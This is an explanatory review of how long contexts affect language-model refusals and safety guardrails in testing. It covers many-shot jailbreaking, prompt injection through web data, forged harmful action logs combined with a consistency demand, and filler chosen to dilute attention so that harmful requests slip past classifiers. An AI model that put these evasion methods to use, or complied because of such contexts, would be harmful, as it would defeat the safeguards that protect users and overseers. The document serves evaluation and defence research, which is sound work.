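# Benign and adversarial long contexts in tests of language model safety

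## Two kinds of long context

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests, then test whether the training worked. Most of these tests give the model only the harmful request. Long-context safety tests surround the request with a large amount of other text, because people increasingly use models with long inputs such as case files, code repositories or records of hours of automated work. The surrounding text can change whether the model refuses.

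Two tests can use the same request, for a web page that imitates a bank's login screen and collects passwords. In the first test, the request follows 100,000 tokens of build logs that a coding agent (a language model that works through a task by calling software tools) produced while compiling a program. In the second, it follows a file of the same length that somebody assembled solely to get the model to write the page. A model may refuse in the first test and comply in the second. A developer who has run only the first test can correctly report a refusal rate at 100,000 tokens, but that rate covers only requests that follow build logs.

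### Tokens, windows and what fills them

Models read text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, everything in a request counts toward it, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), all earlier messages, documents, images, and tool results. The model's own output counts too. A user who types two lines may therefore be adding them to a very long context they didn't write.

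At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, the largest held 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, found that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023 to June 2025, when its data end. Ordinary work can fill a good part of this space. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a customer describes a coding agent that uses more than 100,000 tokens to search monitoring tools, databases and source code. This testimonial comes from a product announcement, so it is better evidence that such use is possible than that it is common.

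A model that accepts a million tokens does not use them all equally well. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. In a safety test, a change in refusals over a long context may therefore be part of a general decline that also affects harmless tasks.

### Refusal training on short exchanges

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests in training that comes after they have learned to predict text. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, the developer supplies a prompt with two answers, one preferred (such as a refusal) and one rejected (such as the harmful instructions). Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference copy of the model. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread over many turns, notes that this method is limited because it scores complete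 answers under a fixed prompt. In a long conversation or agent task, each reply becomes part of the next input, so the histories the model receives drift away from the prompts it was trained on.

Those prompts are mostly short, at least in public safety datasets. To test whether this matters, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, built safety training examples averaging 40,900 tokens, and a second set with the same questions and answers but without the long text. Models trained on the short set, mixed with ordinary long-context data, improved less on a long-context safety test than models trained on the full examples. The test was multiple choice and the models compared had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger systems. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that current safety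 training concentrates on short interactions and does little to shape behaviour over long contexts. Large developers may now train on longer material than the public datasets contain.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils, as scored by a judge. The judge can be a person but is often another language model. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also accept a task and fail at it.

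In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the tasks of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step jobs for agents, and measured refusals and task completion separately. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the harmful tasks without padding and far fewer at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could not complete even harmless tasks, so the drop in refusals did not lead to harm. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate instead rose from about 5% to about 40%, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training may have caused the extra refusals, and they doubt that refusal rate is a good measure of safety when the cause of the refusals is unknown.

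An attack success rate has its own weaknesses, beginning with the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write its expected value as

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true share of successful attacks, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their worked example two systems both have an α of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its errors fall differently on the two systems, however, and the measured rates come out at 0.6 and 0.46.

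Long documents give a judge more opportunities to go wrong. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in their benchmark *LongSafety* (separate from Huang and colleagues' dataset of the same name) that existing judges often lost track of the context. For example, an answer that repeats an attack from the document to explain the defence is safe, but a judge that has not followed the document may mark it as harmful.

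The success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A rate that counts the best of many answers therefore cannot be compared with one that counts a single answer.

### What the filler contains, and whether anyone chose it

Filler is the text that surrounds a harmful request and makes the context long, whatever it contains. Sorting filler by content does not reliably separate attacks from ordinary use. Huang and colleagues group contexts by whether none, part or all of the filler is harmful. The fully harmful class includes both crime fiction and many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This grouping makes sense for building training data, since both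 kinds of text are full of harmful content. It is less useful for judging what an attacker can achieve, because crime fiction, unlike many-shot jailbreaking, is not written to make a language model comply.

Long contexts differ in whether the filler is neutral or harmful text. They also differ in whether someone chose the filler for its effect on refusal or it is incidental, included for some other reason. These distinctions are separate, so together they give four cases.

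| Content of the filler | How it came to be there | Example | Kind of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Incidental | Build logs from a coding agent's work | Benign |
| Neutral | Chosen | Harmless text that an attacker places around a request to weaken refusal | Adversarial |
| Harmful | Incidental | A moderation team's archive of reported posts, or an agent's record of its own violations | Benign |
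| Harmful | Chosen | Many-shot jailbreaking | Adversarial |

Benign length is long context included for reasons other than its effect on refusal. Adversarial length is long context whose content, order or placement somebody chose to make the model comply with a harmful request. The category depends on purpose, so an archive of threats and slurs can be benign length and a page of meaningless Latin can be adversarial length.

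In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Latin placeholder text as an attack. They filled the context to lengths at which models' safeguards tended to fail and added an instruction meant to elicit compliance. Hadeliya and colleagues also used meaningless text, in their case random tokens, alongside fiction and Wikipedia articles. They inserted it deliberately but did not select it to lower refusals, so it is a fair stand-in for incidental filler.

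Tests seldom cover long contexts that contain harmful text only incidentally, as a moderation archive does, although such contexts arise in normal operation. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) comes close. It scattered harmful passages through long inputs, varied their share and position, and measured whether models could find them, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request that follows such text.

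*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the agent's own record. It covers agents that store accounts of past tasks and consult them later. When such agents accumulated records of harmful tasks carried out successfully, the attack success rate kept rising as they continued to work. The experimenters supplied the harmful tasks and kept only the completed ones, so the experiment does not show how often a deployed agent would build up such a record, but it does suggest what could happen if one did.

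Benchmark builders can also select the requests. Lu and colleagues had workers search the web for documents by safety keyword and write three instructions for each document, then kept the instruction most likely to produce an unsafe answer. The documents are natural, and their writers had no model in mind, but the benchmark's safety rate does not estimate how often models give unsafe answers when working with the documents people ordinarily upload.

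### Why sampling matters more than intent

A model receives a sequence of tokens and has no access to the intent behind it. If two sequences are identical, the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers, regardless of who assembled the sequences or why. Defining adversarial length by intent would be simpler, but the definition would rely on information the model doesn't have.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) studied a kind of text that can have a benign or an adversarial origin. It gave 17 models short scenarios in which a log already contained three harmful actions, and asked each model to pick the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. In practice, such a log might come from a faulty planning component, another model with weaker safety training, or an attacker who forged it. A forged log and a genuine one with the same words would have produced the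 same results in this test. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never picked an unsafe option. With one added sentence that demanded consistency with the prior history, they did so in 91% to 98% of the scenarios. With the same sentence but an all-safe history, no model did so in more than 8%. The histories were only three actions long, so the experiment did not test the effect of length.

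Benign and adversarial long contexts differ in how they are selected. Let r(c, q) be the probability that a model refuses request q after context c. Because r does not depend on who wrote c, the difference appears only across many contexts. A refusal rate under benign length is an average of r over contexts from some source, such as the logs of one company's agents at around 100,000 tokens. An attacker instead tries out contexts, or reasons about them, and keeps one for which r is low. Ordinary work could in principle produce the same text by accident, but the chance is negligible for something as peculiar as hundreds of staged dialogues.

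The origin of the filler therefore matters to a tester, even though it makes no difference to the model's output if the text is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only relative to a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and the conditions of the attack. In a long-context test, those conditions have to include how the filler was sampled: where it came from, how long it was, and whether anybody looked at the model's answers before deciding to keep it. Without that information, two teams could both report a 95% refusal rate at 100,000 tokens even though they measured different things.

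Contexts that contain planted instructions are easy to mislabel as benign. An attacker can hide instructions in web data that an agent later reads, and they then enter the context as if they were a legitimate request from the user. Rodríguez Salgado credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2023. A build log with one such line is no longer benign, even though almost all of it is build output, because someone chose that line for its effect on the model. Testers who collect filler from live systems or the open web have to screen it for planted text before they can call the result a benign measurement.

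A tester who knows only a model's average refusal rate over benign contexts of a given length can conclude little about its refusal rate when an attacker chooses the context, even for the same harmful requests and at the same length. The model may refuse much less often in some rare contexts that barely affect the average. A stronger conclusion requires evidence that the same weakness lowers refusal in both kinds of context, or that the two rates rise and fall together where researchers have measured both.

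## Refusal among documents, logs and tool output

A model that refuses an explicit harmful request presented alone usually still refuses it when the surrounding text wasn't chosen to affect refusal. In a control condition of *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 97% of directly stated harmful requests without filler and to 91% with 64,000 tokens of filler. Other experiments have found larger changes in both directions, though something other than length may explain the changes in several of them.

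### Agent tasks with long filler

Hadeliya and colleagues added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark in their main experiments, and 800,000 in a further test of GPT-4.1-nano. The benchmark's public test set has 44 distinct tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and uses simulated tools in place of services such as web search and social media. The researchers used only the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call. All the models could complete these versions without filler, so a failure with filler probably comes from the context rather than the task's difficulty.

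They used four types of filler:

- random tokens from a tokenizer's vocabulary;
- fiction in five genres, unrelated to the task;
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on the task's general subject, such as an article about propaganda for a disinformation task;
- descriptions of other tasks, some harmful and some harmless, with an instruction to ignore them.

The last type is one of the few tests of harmful text that is in the context only incidentally. The filler came either before the task, as when an agent already has a long history, or after it, as when a user adds material to an earlier request. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

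| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | High at every length up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest length tried |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
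| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |

Hadeliya and colleagues give two inconsistent accounts of the fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate. Their abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but according to their results section the rate halved by 200,000 tokens, which would leave it at about 40%. Both describe a fall, but its size is uncertain, so anyone who cites one figure should also cite the other.

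DeepSeek-V3.1 is arguably the most informative of the four models because it stayed competent. Up to 50,000 tokens, meaningless filler slightly lowered its refusal rate and slightly raised its score on harmful tasks.

The type and position of the filler also affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks after fiction, then after relevant articles, then after random tokens, and lowest among other task descriptions. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the filler came before the task. An agent's logs normally precede the latest request and are more orderly than random tokens, so a test with random tokens after the task may understate how much harm an agent could complete in ordinary use. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real code or tool logs. They also accessed the models through commercial services, whose own safety filters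 may have caused some of the refusals.

### When a low harm score means incompetence

An agent does harm only if it accepts a harmful task and also manages to carry it out. As an approximation,

average harm score = (1 − ρ) × k

where ρ is the refusal rate and k is the average score on the tasks that the model accepts. Filler can lower the harm score through either factor.

For GPT-4.1-nano, the share of accepted tasks fell from about 95% to about 60%, which alone would reduce the harm score to 63% of its original value. The model's score on harmless tasks halved. If its skill at harmful tasks declined equally, the two changes together would leave about 32% of the original harm score (0.63 × 0.5). Hadeliya and colleagues measured a threefold drop, close to this estimate. By this estimate, lost competence contributed somewhat more to the drop than refusal. The estimate is rough because models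 sometimes refuse harmless tasks too, and the calculation counts those refusals as incompetence.

For Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, k was close to zero, so its refusal rate hardly affected its harm score. GPT-5 accepted so few harmful tasks to begin with that its harm score could not fall much.

This confound becomes more serious as models improve. A low harm score at 200,000 tokens doesn't show that a more capable successor will be safe, because the successor may be able to complete the harmful tasks at that length. A rise in refusals doesn't necessarily mean greater caution either. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its competence continued to decline. Testers can partly separate caution from competence by running matched harmless tasks with the same filler in the same position.

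### Refusals after the work has begun

An agent can refuse as soon as it reads the task or only after making several tool calls. Hadeliya and colleagues call the second pattern delayed refusal. In their setup, a model might run a harmful search and then decline to post the result on social media. Both patterns count toward the refusal rate, although in the delayed case the agent has already acted.

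Only a small share of refusals were of this kind, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suspect that long filler makes it harder for a model to recognise the harm at the start. They also suggest that many early steps have legitimate uses. Searching for a person's name is harmless in most tasks, and a model may reasonably wait until the purpose is clear. How much a late refusal matters therefore depends on the first steps. AgentHarm's tools are simulated, so nothing happens outside the test, but a deployed agent could have sent an email or copied a file before it stopped.

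AgentHarm's scoring rubric gives partial credit for completed steps even when the model later refuses, so the harm score reflects some of what the model did before refusing. A tester who reports only refusals would miss those steps. Reporting the number of tool calls before each refusal would fix this with little extra work, since the agent's trajectory (the full record of its messages and tool calls) already contains that information.

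### Requests about documents

In the AgentHarm experiment, the filler was unrelated to the model's task. People more often put documents into a context because they want the model to use them. Lu and colleagues tested requests of this kind in *LongSafety*, with 1,543 documents or sets of documents averaging 5,424 words. Of the 16 models tested, only the two Claude 3.5 models responded safely to more than 55% of the requests. All 16 responded safely more often when they received the instruction without the document. Adding the document lowered GPT-4o's safety rate from 73.7% to 40.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.2% to 13.4%.

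The scoring rule exaggerates these gaps. With a document, a request counted as safe only if the model answered safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. If documents had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, its answers would be unsafe 25.8% of the time in each position. At most 51.6% of requests would then get an unsafe answer in at least one position, so the safety rate would be at least 48.4%. The measured rate was 13.4%, so the scoring rule cannot explain most of the fall. For Gemini-1.5-flash, the same calculation gives a minimum of 54.6%, and Lu and colleagues measured 53.0%. The rule could therefore account for nearly all of that model's decline if no request got unsafe answers in both positions.

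Lu and colleagues then took 400 of the requests and compared four kinds of context: none, random words, a document on a different safety issue, and the original document. All four models they tested were least safe with the original document. Random words and the document on a different issue had similar effects. For the GPT-4o models, relevance caused most of the drop in safety. Their safety rate fell sharply when the researchers added the 500 most relevant words and changed little as the context grew further. The Llama models continued to become less safe as the context grew, and the kind of text made little difference.

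Even a few paragraphs can change a model's answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages that match the user's question and gives them to the model. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with the paragraphs. Most of the retrieved paragraphs contained nothing harmful, and the rate was still 7.9% when the model received only harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless paragraphs.

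An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use and sometimes added its own knowledge, although the instructions told it to use only the paragraphs. Those instructions are also a possible cause of the unsafe answers, because the model did not receive them in the condition without documents. A request to summarise sources may encourage the model to answer regardless of what the sources contain.

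Their results include another case of incompetence that looks like safety. Gemma-7B gave slightly fewer unsafe answers when given harmless paragraphs than when given none. But on harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. It often claimed that the documents lacked information they contained.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a more recent benchmark, separates relevance from harmful content. It gave five small open models harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, Wikipedia documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Three classifiers decided by majority vote whether each response was unsafe. Documents with the answer produced the most unsafe responses in every model, and random documents produced the fewest.

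With random documents, models more often declined because the text did not contain the answer, but they did not necessarily become more likely to refuse on grounds of harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser classify these two kinds of refusal separately, and a model that declines for lack of information might comply when given a document that supplies it. With on-topic documents, three of the five models returned to roughly the rate they had without documents, or below it. Phi-4 was slightly less safe. Qwen-2.5-7B was much less safe, and in one example it said that the documents lacked the answer and then gave one from its own knowledge. The study ran each model once on 346 questions, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

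These experiments gave conflicting results on whether unrelated text weakens safety. Llama-3.1-8B was safest after random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, but in *LongSafety* random words seem to have reduced its safety almost as much as relevant documents did. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. When a factual question asks for missing information, a model can reply that the documents don't cover it, but it can write or brainstorm without any source. The results are more consistent for relevant text, which weakens the safety of at least some models more than unrelated text of the same length does. A tester who puts every harmful request after the same build logs would therefore miss a weakness that ordinary use can expose. Benign tests should include documents on the subject of the request, provided that nobody selected them based on the model's answers.

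### Tool output and the number of calls

An agent also adds to its own context as it works, because each tool call returns text or images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in 11 multimodal models, which take images as well as text, using almost 8,000 harmful image-question pairs from three benchmarks. In one condition the models answered directly. In the other they could first use tools to label the image's contents, zoom in, extract its text or run code on it, repeatedly up to a limit.

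On average, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of the requests without tools and 38.0% with them, a rise of 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% in relative terms. The rise ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, and no model improved on any of the three benchmarks. The wording of the prompt does not seem to be the cause, since tools added 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with the longer one on five proprietary models. Takehi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-Flash's agentic vision mode, a commercial product with built-in tools, and found a rise of 15.2 points over the ordinary model.

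The average combines changes in both directions. On the largest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 others only when it had them. If the paired counts that Takehi and colleagues give for their significance tests cover every request, the net rise across all models is about 5.0 points, reasonably close to the 5.7 they report. Individual results fit less well. For Qwen3-VL on one benchmark, the paired counts imply a rise of about 4.5 points, but the reported rates differ by 16. The overall finding looks sound, but the figures for single models need some caution.

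Takehi and colleagues propose that the rise is due to dilution, in which the harmful request loses influence as its share of the context shrinks. For each model, they took the requests it had refused without tools and grouped them by the number of tool calls it made when tools were available. Failures to refuse were close to zero with no calls and became more common with one, two, and three or more calls.

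This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models decided how many calls to make. A model that recognises a harmful request at once can refuse without calling anything, so making no calls may be a result of refusing rather than a cause. Ambiguous images may also lead a model to investigate more and to miss the harm. The selection of cases is also a problem, because every request in the analysis began as a refusal, so answers could only change towards compliance, and requests that the model refused only with tools were left out. Some borderline requests would probably have received a different answer on a second try even without tools. Randomly assigning the number of calls would deal with the first problem, and including all requests would deal with the selection problem.

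Takehi and colleagues also tested whether repeating the request helps. After a model had used tools and given its final answer, they discarded that answer, showed the model the original image and question again, and asked for a new answer, without adding a warning or mentioning safety. Failures to refuse fell for every model, by 7.6% on average. The researchers don't state whether this is relative or in percentage points. A relative fall would bring the rate from 38.0% to about 35.1%, roughly halfway back to the rate without tools. A fall of 7.6 points would bring it to 30.4%, below the rate without tools. The researchers describe the remedy as partial, which fits the relative reading better.

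Repetition may have helped because it put the harmful request back near the end of the context. But it also gave the model a second attempt, this time without the ability to call tools. A fairer comparison would discard the first answer and ask for another without repeating the request. Until someone runs that comparison, repetition is a promising and inexpensive safeguard, but its success is only modest evidence for dilution.

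In another control, Takehi and colleagues gave the models only the zoom tool, and in one condition replaced it with a fake that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rates were almost the same, 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake, so distraction by new visual information in the tool results is probably not the main cause. The fake tool still added an image and another step to the context, so the control does not rule out an effect of length or of simply working in a setting with tools.

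### The format of tool descriptions

An agent's context contains a specification of each available tool before the agent makes its first call. The specification gives the tool's name, purpose and inputs, usually in a structured text format called JSON. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, examined whether these specifications affect refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot. It refused 3% of the same requests as an agent, when its context also included a role description, tool-use instructions and the specifications.

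To find the cause, Pan and colleagues examined the internal activations of three open models. They tested how well the refusal direction, a direction in those activations along which higher values tend to accompany refusal, separated harmful requests from minimally edited harmless versions. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 being chance.

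| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompt | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chatbot prompt of the same length as the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent prompt with ordinary tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent prompt with the specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent prompt with ordinary formatting but nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

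Extra length explains only a small part of the loss, from about 6% in Llama to about 30% in Qwen. Rewriting the specifications in plain text recovers much of the separation, while replacing their words with nonsense has little effect. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action. When they changed Llama's activations to counteract the shift that the format produces, its refusals of harmful agent tasks rose from 5.0% to 47.5%. When the change was twice as strong, 77.5% of its outputs were unusable.

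The length control measures the internal signal, not the refusal rate, and it matches only the length of an agent's initial prompt, which is far short of 100,000 tokens. It still suggests that tool specifications could explain the results of Takehi and colleagues, whose models received them only in the condition with tools. Tool specifications can't explain the changes that Hadeliya and colleagues observed, because their agents had the tools at every length of filler.

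Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard. The same model first judges the request with the specifications in plain text, and the agent runs with the usual format only if the model considers the request safe. Across four models on AgentHarm, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check with the usual format reached 45.0%, so both the extra check and the plain text helped on average. However, GPT-5.4-mini refused more often when the check kept the usual format (66.4% against 57.4%).

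Any realistic test of an agent would show the effect of tool specifications, since the agent cannot work without them. A test that pastes an agent's old logs into a chatbot prompt would miss this effect, because it leaves out the short block of tool descriptions at the start. Even if the logs contained 100,000 tokens of real work, the test could overestimate how often the agent refuses.

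## How neutral text weakens the signal to refuse

Takehi and colleagues could not isolate dilution as the cause of missed refusals in tool-using models, but other researchers have looked for it inside models. In the proposed mechanism, the model gives less attention to the harmful text as the context grows, the internal signal that accompanies refusal weakens, and the model refuses less often. Each step needs its own evidence, because a model that gives much less attention to the request may still have enough signal to refuse.

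### How attention divides among tokens

Language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer does this with many attention heads that work in parallel. For the token being processed, a head scores every earlier token for relevance. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the resulting weights add up to 1. Every added token therefore takes some weight from the others, even if its own score is low.

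Suppose a harmful passage has m tokens with score s, and the filler has n tokens with score 0. Since e^0 is 1, the filler contributes n to the total and the passage contributes m·e^s. The passage's share of the attention is

share = m·e^s / (m·e^s + n)

With m = 20 and s = 5, the passage contributes about 2,968. It gets 92% of the attention among 250 tokens of filler but 8.5% among 32,000, even though its score is the same. To keep half of the attention, it would need a score of ln(n/m), which is 2.5 at the shorter length and 7.4 at the longer one. Because this score grows only with the logarithm of the length, a model could in principle learn to make up for dilution.

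Raising the filler's score from 0 to 2 also makes each filler token count e^2, or about 7.4, times as much, which cuts the passage's share at 32,000 tokens from 8.5% to 1.2%. Reaching 1.2% with neutral filler would take about 236,000 tokens. An attacker can therefore reduce the passage's share by choosing filler that draws more attention, without adding length.

The formula describes a single attention head with fixed scores. A real model has hundreds of heads or more, their scores depend on position and content, and later layers can use information that earlier layers have already copied elsewhere. The calculation shows how neutral text can reduce attention to a harmful passage, but it does not predict how often a model will refuse.

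### Guardrails on long inputs

The most detailed experiment on dilution concerns guardrails, which are separate classifiers that label a model's input or output safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 open guardrail models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 configurations. It embedded short labelled examples from 17 safety benchmarks in Wikipedia text at five positions and eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The main measure was unsafe recall, the share of unsafe examples that a guardrail labels unsafe.

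Filler makes an input longer and also shrinks the unsafe passage's share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs made entirely of copies of the unsafe passage. They later repeated the main test with other kinds of filler on six guardrails.

| Input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in English Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
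| Unsafe passage repeated to fill the input | 85.4% | 67.5% |
| Unsafe passage in chat conversations (six guardrails) | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Unsafe passage in source code (six guardrails) | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe passage in Chinese Wikipedia text (six guardrails) | 71.7% | 38.7% |

The averages in the first row match those for the 13 models, with the strict setting used where there is a choice. Over all 15 configurations, recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0%. Recall on safe examples hardly changed on average, so the guardrails mostly shifted towards labelling examples "safe" rather than making more errors in both directions.

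Recall fell by 50.9 points with neutral filler and by 17.9 points with repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and that length itself has a smaller effect. The split is approximate because repetition has effects besides keeping the harmful passage's share of the text constant. It gives the guardrail many chances to detect the harm, which could hide part of the effect of length. But guardrails were probably trained on very little text that repeats itself for 30,000 words, so repetition could also cause failures of its own.

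Among the guardrails, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost only 14.8 points, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. But at the longest context length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs did not follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues scored these as errors. Some of WildGuard's drop therefore reflects a loss of competence, as in the agent tests of Hadeliya and colleagues, and may have little to do with how it judges harm.

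The position of the unsafe passage had a large effect, which the one-head formula leaves out. When the text was a user's prompt, guardrails detected unsafe passages at the beginning or end more often than those in between. The gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384 words.

### From attention to the verdict

To trace the failure inside the models, Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guardrails at the last token of the input, where they form their verdict. Averaged over all heads and layers, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew 128 times longer. In the one-head example, the same growth in filler reduces the share by a factor of 11, so the guardrails' attention to the passage fell less than that example would suggest.

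The researchers then compared the scores that each guardrail gave to "unsafe" and "safe" as its next word. The average margin in favour of "unsafe" shrank in all six guardrails with neutral filler, but mostly stayed level or rose slightly with the repeated passage. Attention on the passage also increased when it was repeated, which is almost guaranteed because repetition leaves little else to attend to. The steady margin is more informative, because it suggests that length alone did not push these guardrails towards "safe".

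Attention, margin and recall were correlated across 48 combinations of guardrail and length, with partial correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 after the researchers controlled for length. But all 48 points come from the same six models, so lasting differences between the models may account for part of the pattern. Chen and colleagues say that the correlations do not establish strict causality.

Their interventions are better evidence of a cause. At the three greatest lengths, the guardrails caught 47.8% of the unsafe passages. When the researchers hid all the filler, the guardrails caught 70.2%. When the researchers instead left only an equally short piece of filler visible, the guardrails labeled it "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the harmful passage remained. The 24.0% also suggests that some apparent detections in long inputs are false alarms that coincide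 with a harmful passage.

In a narrower test, the researchers multiplied the attention on the unsafe passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These heads contribute to detection, but the small gain suggests much of the loss arises elsewhere.

### Splitting the input and sharpening attention

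Chen and colleagues propose two remedies that need no further training. One, chunked detection, splits the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately, and flags the whole input if any segment looks unsafe. This restores the harmful passage's share of the text, as long as at least one segment is recognisably harmful on its own.

Attention-head sharpening keeps the input whole and divides the scores in selected heads by a number below 1, which widens the differences between them. In the one-head example, dividing by 0.5 doubles the harmful passage's score to 10 and raises its share of attention at 32,000 tokens from 8.5% to 93%. If the filler starts with a score of 2, the same change raises the share only from 1.2% to 20%. If the filler scored higher than the harmful passage, sharpening would lower the passage's share.

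The best settings varied with length, so the researchers fitted a table for choosing them based on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. On held-out inputs, the average F1 score, which combines recall with the accuracy of the "unsafe" labels, rose across six guardrails from 64.9% to 82.0% with chunking and to 76.4% with sharpening. On many-shot jailbreaks, recall rose from 73.6% to 100% with chunking and to 79.8% with sharpening. That test set contains only attacks, so a guardrail that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

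False alarms are the main drawback of chunking and sharpening. With the fitted settings, the guardrails wrongly flagged 29.4% of safe inputs after chunking and 21.9% after sharpening, compared with 16.9% with neither method. Smaller segments create more opportunities for error. At 32,768 words, chunking without the fitted table flagged 34.9% of safe inputs with 512-word segments and 75.5% with 64-word segments.

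Real logs and documents could cause even more false alarms than the Wikipedia filler, because Chen and colleagues discarded every filler passage that any of several guardrails marked unsafe. Chunking also processed up to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check. Sharpening processed at most 1.8 times as many, but it works only on models whose internals the operator can change.

### Classifiers and a model's own refusals

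Developers usually build guardrails by training an existing language model further. Chen and colleagues compared their six guardrails with the original models and found that largely the same heads attended to the harmful passage. Guardrail training had strengthened these heads, and at the greatest length the leading ones gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as they did in the original models. Attention in an ordinary chat model may therefore be at least as easy to dilute as in a guardrail.

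A chat model will not necessarily comply with a harmful request that a guardrail would miss. The guardrail fails when it misses the request and answers "safe", but a chat model that misses the request cannot carry it out. Dilution leads to harm only if it weakens the refusal signal more than it weakens the model's ability to follow the request. *LongGuard* did not test this, because a guardrail only classifies text.

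Other results also give reason not to treat guardrails as a proxy for refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues found that, at the same lengths of filler, refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others, which would not be expected from dilution alone. Filler on the same subject as the unsafe passage slightly raised the guardrails' recall, but Lu and colleagues found that relevant documents made chat models less safe.

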